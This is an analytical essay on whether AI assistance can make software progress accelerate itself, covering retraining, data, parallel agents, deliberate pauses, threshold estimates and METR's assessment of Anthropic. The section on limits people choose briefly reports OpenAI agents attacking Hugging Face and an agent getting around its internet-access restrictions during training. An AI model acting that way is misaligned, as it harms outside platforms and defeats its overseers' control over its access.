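Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an acceleration without preventing it. In its simulations, the acceleration takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the acceleration lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. A separate theoretical analysis in the paper gives a shorter delay because it assumes that developers will already have shortened their training runs by the time the acceleration begins.

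Those conclusions depend on researchers finding improvements quickly enough to make the shorter runs worthwhile. Some steps, such as checking that a new model works properly, may also have a minimum length. But developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Post-training usually takes much less time than pre-training, and changes to scaffolding require no training at all. Retraining time therefore seems more likely to delay progress than to stop it on its own.

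### Data and feedback from the real world

Laboratories can train a model to write code because there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program works. For many other jobs, few people record how they do the work, and it may take months to find out whether they did it well. A model that learns only from existing records might remain mediocre at management even after it becomes excellent at programming.

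Forethought considers the objection that AI companies would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It looked for data shortages severe enough to stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating and doubts that there are any. The objection depends on AI systems continuing to need as many examples as they do now. People learn most jobs from far fewer, so better algorithms could reduce the need for data. But people still have to practise, and even an algorithm that learns quickly from feedback has to wait for it.

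Slow feedback matters most where experiments involve living things. News India Times gives the example of cancer research, where experiments can take years. If ten experiments each take two years and each depends on the last, they take twenty years however intelligent the researcher is. A more intelligent researcher might need only five experiments, but those would still take ten years.

AI companies can avoid some of this waiting by building practice environments, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more of these environments than exist today. He argues that wherever AI systems could practise thousands of times and check their answers, they have gone from worse than most people to better than the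 best within a few years. He thinks AI research is also a field of this kind.

That argument is convincing for tasks with clear scores, such as making code run faster, but weaker for tasks whose results are hard to simulate. A model that practises negotiating with simulated customers will learn what works on them, and however quickly the environment was built, someone still has to find out whether real customers behave the same way.

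A shortage of real-world data is more likely to make AI progress uneven than to stop algorithmic progress. Researchers can keep improving training methods by testing them on code and mathematics, which takes hours or days, while abilities that depend on slow feedback lag behind. In that case, better software would not make AI superhuman at everything at once.

### Human judgement and accumulated friction

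Even if AI systems do much of the work in a research project, people may still have to do the parts that take longest. Suppose people have to do a tenth of the work, such as choosing which problems to pursue, and AI systems do the rest instantly. If the stages have to follow one another, the project goes at most ten times faster. Adding AI labour would not raise this limit, but halving the human share would double it.

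The rate at which the human share shrinks therefore matters. Tadepalli models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example above, only greater capability raises the tenfold limit. If a developer used every improvement to run more copies of the same system, the tasks left to its human staff would soon hold back its research.

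Choosing problems may be one of the last tasks to automate, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but pursued poor ideas. Training a model to choose well is also hard, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Nobody knows how long this limitation will last. A laboratory could partly compensate for poor judgement by having agents try more ideas, but the extra experiments would need more compute, which is already scarce.

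The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that many small obstacles like these will add up, making progress look closer to linear than exponential, even though he expects AI systems to become central to building their successors. A self-amplifying loop has to stay efficient as it runs, but Lambert expects more waste and repetition as laboratories apply more compute and agents to a problem.

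One source of friction is that automated research works best on a single number, such as the loss on a test. A model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. If an agent improves one score but makes ten others slightly worse, someone else has to fix them. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, particularly in keeping the model good at tasks outside its training.

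Friction would produce the result Lambert expects only if it grew as AI improved, because a fixed amount doesn't change the threshold for acceleration. If a laboratory always wasted a fifth of its research effort, progress would be slower at every stage but could still accelerate. Suppose instead that each doubling of software brings only 0.8 doublings of useful research labour. Forethought's median of 1.2 for r, the returns to research on fixed chips, would then fall to 0.96, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

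Lambert's claim that friction grows rests on experience of how laboratories build models and on an older argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that intelligence would get harder to understand the more scientists learned about it. Lambert does not measure the friction, so it is hard to tell whether it grows fast enough to matter. Better AI systems may also remove some of it, for example by checking a new model on hundreds of tasks that a human team would not have time to examine.

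### More agents in parallel

If judgement is scarce, laboratories can still run enormous numbers of AI agents. In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that this too has sharply diminishing returns. A thousand agents can do a thousand separate tasks about as easily as one agent can do one, but Naam thinks they are not much better than a few at solving a single hard problem that requires a new idea.

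Naam says the clearest evidence on larger teams of agents shows gains that grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. Researchers' models of self-improvement often assume much higher returns. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times.

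Self-improvement would not keep accelerating if research output grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If a group's output rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in agents, a million agents produce six units, and doubling them to two million raises output by only 5%. Under Forethought's median estimate of how quickly improvements get harder to find, the next doubling of software takes 19% more work than the last. The added output would not make up for the added work, so progress would slow down.

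Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. But these figures are poor evidence about parallel agents in particular, because a shortage of compute could explain them just as well as duplicated work. A laboratory with no spare chips cannot run many more experiments, however many its agents propose. The agents may also have improved the experiments instead of adding to them.

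Naam acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect and would like more data. The experiments may underestimate future gains, partly because companies have only recently begun training agents to work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had not worked very well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in 88 hours.

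This achievement shows that a large group can solve a very hard problem, but not how much the size of the group contributed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with the same total computing power each time. A hundred agents might have needed a year, or might have solved it almost as quickly as the original group.

Large groups of AI agents can also have trouble agreeing. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news article, describes a study by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard University. Each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members reinforced each other's guesses. The game required agreement, whereas scientists can pursue rival theories until an experiment decides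 between them. In research, a more serious danger is that thousands of copies of one model will agree too readily and all try the same ideas.

If AI progress comes mainly from testing thousands of small changes, agents can divide up the work, and available compute will probably limit them first. If it depends on rare new ideas, extra copies of the same model may add little, and laboratories will have to wait for a better model or a human insight.

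### Limits that people choose

Governments and companies can also slow or stop progress deliberately, however much improvement is still possible. For example, a company can switch off a training run even if the best possible software is a trillion times more efficient than today's.

OpenAI paused or delayed training more than once in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training that involved tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet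 curbs* (September 2026).

Short pauses have little effect on long-run progress. Even if efficiency normally grew tenfold a year and a pause stopped all work on it, two weeks would set efficiency back by only about 9%. The real loss was probably smaller, because researchers can develop methods while a large run is on hold. OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, according to the newsletter *AI #196*.

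Regulation could last much longer, but its effect depends on what it restricts. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Better algorithms weaken such a rule. If methods become ten times more efficient, a developer can stay just below the threshold and build a model that used to require ten times as much compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or measure capability directly.

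It is also difficult to measure progress accurately enough to control it. *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity improved over time and has proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity is a version of the loss that measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It can track progress in pre-training, but a company could hold it constant and still make its models much more capable through post-training.

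Eth and Davidson imagine governments imposing restrictions when AI progress seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as they tightened and eased lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress might then stay close to a steady exponential rate. Without such adjustments, that would require an unlikely balance between AI's contribution to research and the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

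*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that slowing progress would only delay an intelligence explosion. If AI would otherwise reach the threshold for one in 2032, halving the pace would move that to about 2037. A complete halt would prevent it, but the article calls a halt impossible because any country or company that carried on would gain an advantage. A restriction on only some developers may therefore affect who makes the next advance more than when it happens.

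## Is AI assistance offsetting the rising difficulty?

AI progress can keep accelerating itself only if AI assistance raises research productivity faster than research gets harder. In that case, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with the same staff and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues turned this test into a rough number in September 2026. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

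returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and fill in the terms as follows:

- The returns to research, counting labour and compute together, come to 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year.
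- Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. This comes from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms raise scores as much as an equal increase in compute would.
- There is almost no evidence on how much one more point adds to research effort, so they calculated how large the effect would have to be.

The product of the three terms plays the same role as r, the returns to research on fixed chips, in Forethought's model. If returns are 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. The required gain is about 15% per point, which compounds to nearly a doubling over 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

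### What would move the threshold

The 15% figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table repeats the calculation for several of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
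| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess for all software progress, including data and post-training. At that rate, even the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent years would be enough.

Faster growth in research effort would instead raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues based their figure on the growth of staff and chips, because no laboratory publishes its spending on running AI systems for research. That spending is probably growing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 32%.

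The figure of 4.5 points per doubling could also be wrong. Some improvements help only when training compute grows, so on a fixed stock of chips a doubling of measured efficiency might add fewer points. At three points per doubling, the threshold would be about 23%. But researchers who could no longer get more compute might look harder for methods that suit smaller training runs, which would limit the drop in points per doubling.

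### Where the 9% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly twelvefold gain.

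Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the evidence on how much Mythos accelerated AI research is extremely limited. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also struggle to estimate their own speed-up accurately.

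Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate its benefit. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately, because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were hardly worth doing before. If a researcher gets ten extra charts in an afternoon and needs only one of them, output has risen much more than progress. The amount of code that staff produce has the same weakness as a measure. Anthropic reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers a much lower minimum gain from this, arguing that coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

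The average over 16 points also doesn't show when the gain happened. If the first eight points had made no difference and the next eight had quadrupled productivity, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period but might soon.

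Agents' returns on the NanoGPT speedrun are a reason to doubt that the rise will continue smoothly. METR found that agents produced cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contestants' returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham compares this to apple-picking, because agents quickly take the improvements within their reach and then find little more. A better model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, but each model's contribution may still come mostly in a burst.

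Bursts of progress can also happen when AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only the first. Even if they reduced that stage's compute to almost nothing, the whole run would still need about half as much compute as before. Progress might accelerate on the way to that twofold saving, then stall until AI could improve the second stage too.

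### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.8 times. If Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers are right, Naam's range corresponds to a total productivity gain of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold. Technical workers in METR's survey reported similar gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would leave the loop about 3.6 to 7 times too weak, though most of them did not work with a frontier laboratory's internal models.

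Much of Naam's evidence concerns how long AI systems can do research without help. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. On tasks of about 15 minutes, they succeeded 80% of the time over the first seven months of 2026, and the July results were much the same as the average for the whole period. Benchmark results had suggested that models could handle tasks lasting several hours. Naam also notes that Anthropic's chart of AI involvement in its research showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

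These figures are good evidence that AI systems could not yet run a laboratory by themselves, but much weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an assistant can save a lot of time without being autonomous. If an agent does an hour's work and a researcher spends five minutes correcting it, the task counts as a failure of autonomy, but the agent has still saved the researcher 55 minutes. The lack of improvement by July is also hard to interpret, since researchers may give better models harder tasks.

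Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in the benchmarks, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he could be wrong too. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic and says the case has to rest on many assumptions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More direct evidence appeared on 5 November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's researchers had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the report at length. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key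 staff.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

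METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress. Forethought attributes about half of past progress to software and half to compute. If compute kept contributing the same amount while the overall rate doubled, software's contribution would have tripled, from half the original overall rate to one and a half times that rate.

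Infobae reports that METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the same assumptions, software would have contributed about 0.7 without AI instead of 1.5, so AI would have roughly doubled the pace of software progress.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

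With Forethought's median allowances for duplicated work and for research's dependence on compute, 12 times as much labour would make software progress only about 2.1 times faster, so the gap between 12 and 2 does not by itself show that the staff were exaggerating. A twelvefold gain would be just enough to put the loop above the threshold from Cunningham and colleagues if it came from a rise of 16 index points. The newest internal models presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain may not be enough.

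METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

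### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help competitors go faster.

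McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to tell by how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report disagreements within METR's team and two reasons why the estimate might be too high. First, the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work might be slower. Second, Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR also recognised that the estimate could be too low, because progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research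 tasks.

The estimate has also risen as Anthropic has included newer models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and a later one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7-fold. METR's figure of 1.9 includes internal models, and thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

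A jump can have causes other than AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have brought future gains forward by building a much larger model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate. Todd also considered a feedback loop in which AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, but thought it was not the cause. METR also allows for other causes early on, but attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

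An earlier acceleration did not require AI to do any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. People had found a productive new training method, and scores rose faster while they exploited it. Anthropic could have found another such method.

### Discoveries outside the laboratories

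If AI is making research much more productive, public records of discovery might show it too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, compares many such records from before and after the start of 2026. The results differ greatly between fields:

| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
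| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no clear change |

The acceleration is clearest in cybersecurity, though it is somewhat smaller for the most severe flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly, perhaps partly because attackers can exploit a flaw months after it is discovered.

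Progress in mathematics has probably accelerated as well, but it is harder to measure because papers vary so much in importance. METR counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI's help in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. A mathematician and Claude found a counterexample to it.

METR examined seven records of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any. They included the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program and Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems. Gurobi's four releases from 2022 to 2025 improved its speed by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. An AI system set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before. The seven also included the exponent of matrix multiplication, which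 OpenAI's proofs lowered sharply within two months of METR's note.

This seems hard to reconcile with a threefold acceleration in Anthropic's software progress. METR suggests that laboratories may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. Outsiders also have less capable AI help, because Anthropic deliberately limits how well its public models can help develop frontier AI. Few of the seven records closely resemble frontier training, where developers can gain from better data and new kinds of practice tasks as well as from optimising a fixed piece of code.

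The rise in reported security flaws may reflect higher spending more than higher productivity. Companies have paid for a great deal of searching, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If ten times as much searching finds four times as many flaws, discovery has sped up even though each flaw takes more searching than before.

### Why a doubled pace does not settle r

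For the same reason, AI progress can accelerate while r is below 1 and improvements keep getting harder to find, if laboratories keep adding chips, staff and money. The table uses Forethought's growth law and starts each case with a software doubling that takes three months. In the third case, each time its software doubles, the laboratory also doubles its chips for running AI researchers and its chips for experiments.

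| Case | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r is 1.2, chips fixed | 3 months | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| r is 0.6, chips fixed | 3 months | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| r is 0.6, chips double each time | 3 months | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Progress accelerates far more in the third case than in the first, but only in the first could software progress sustain its own acceleration. Someone who looked only at the pace of progress would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about r.

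METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a laboratory can also use more compute for experiments and for running AI agents. AI's contribution could therefore grow partly because the laboratory uses more of it, not only because the models improve. If Anthropic ran ten times as many agents this year, part of the 80% that METR attributes to AI would come from using more chips rather than from the software loop.

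Adopting AI assistants could also give software progress a one-time boost. Suppose it doubled the speed of progress, r was 0.6, and nothing else changed. Progress would slow to its old speed after five more doublings of software, which would take about ten months if software had previously doubled every three months. A laboratory that kept adding chips and staff could mask this slowdown for years.

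Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips help build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can sustain an acceleration even when software improvements alone cannot. The acceleration would be slower than one driven by software alone, because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres, and a shortage of either would weaken the loop.

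The distinction matters for forecasts that extend the recent trend. In thezvi's view, a naive extrapolation suggests fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. If growing budgets caused much of the acceleration, those dates depend on budgets continuing to grow, but if better models caused most of it, progress could keep accelerating on the chips Anthropic already has.

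Anthropic could separate these explanations by comparing the pace of its software progress with the growth of its staff, experiment compute and spending on agents. If the pace kept rising after accounting for all three, that would be strong evidence that r was above 1. METR had access to data on headcount, agent spending and past efficiency gains, but the public version of its report does not include enough of this data for others to make the comparison.
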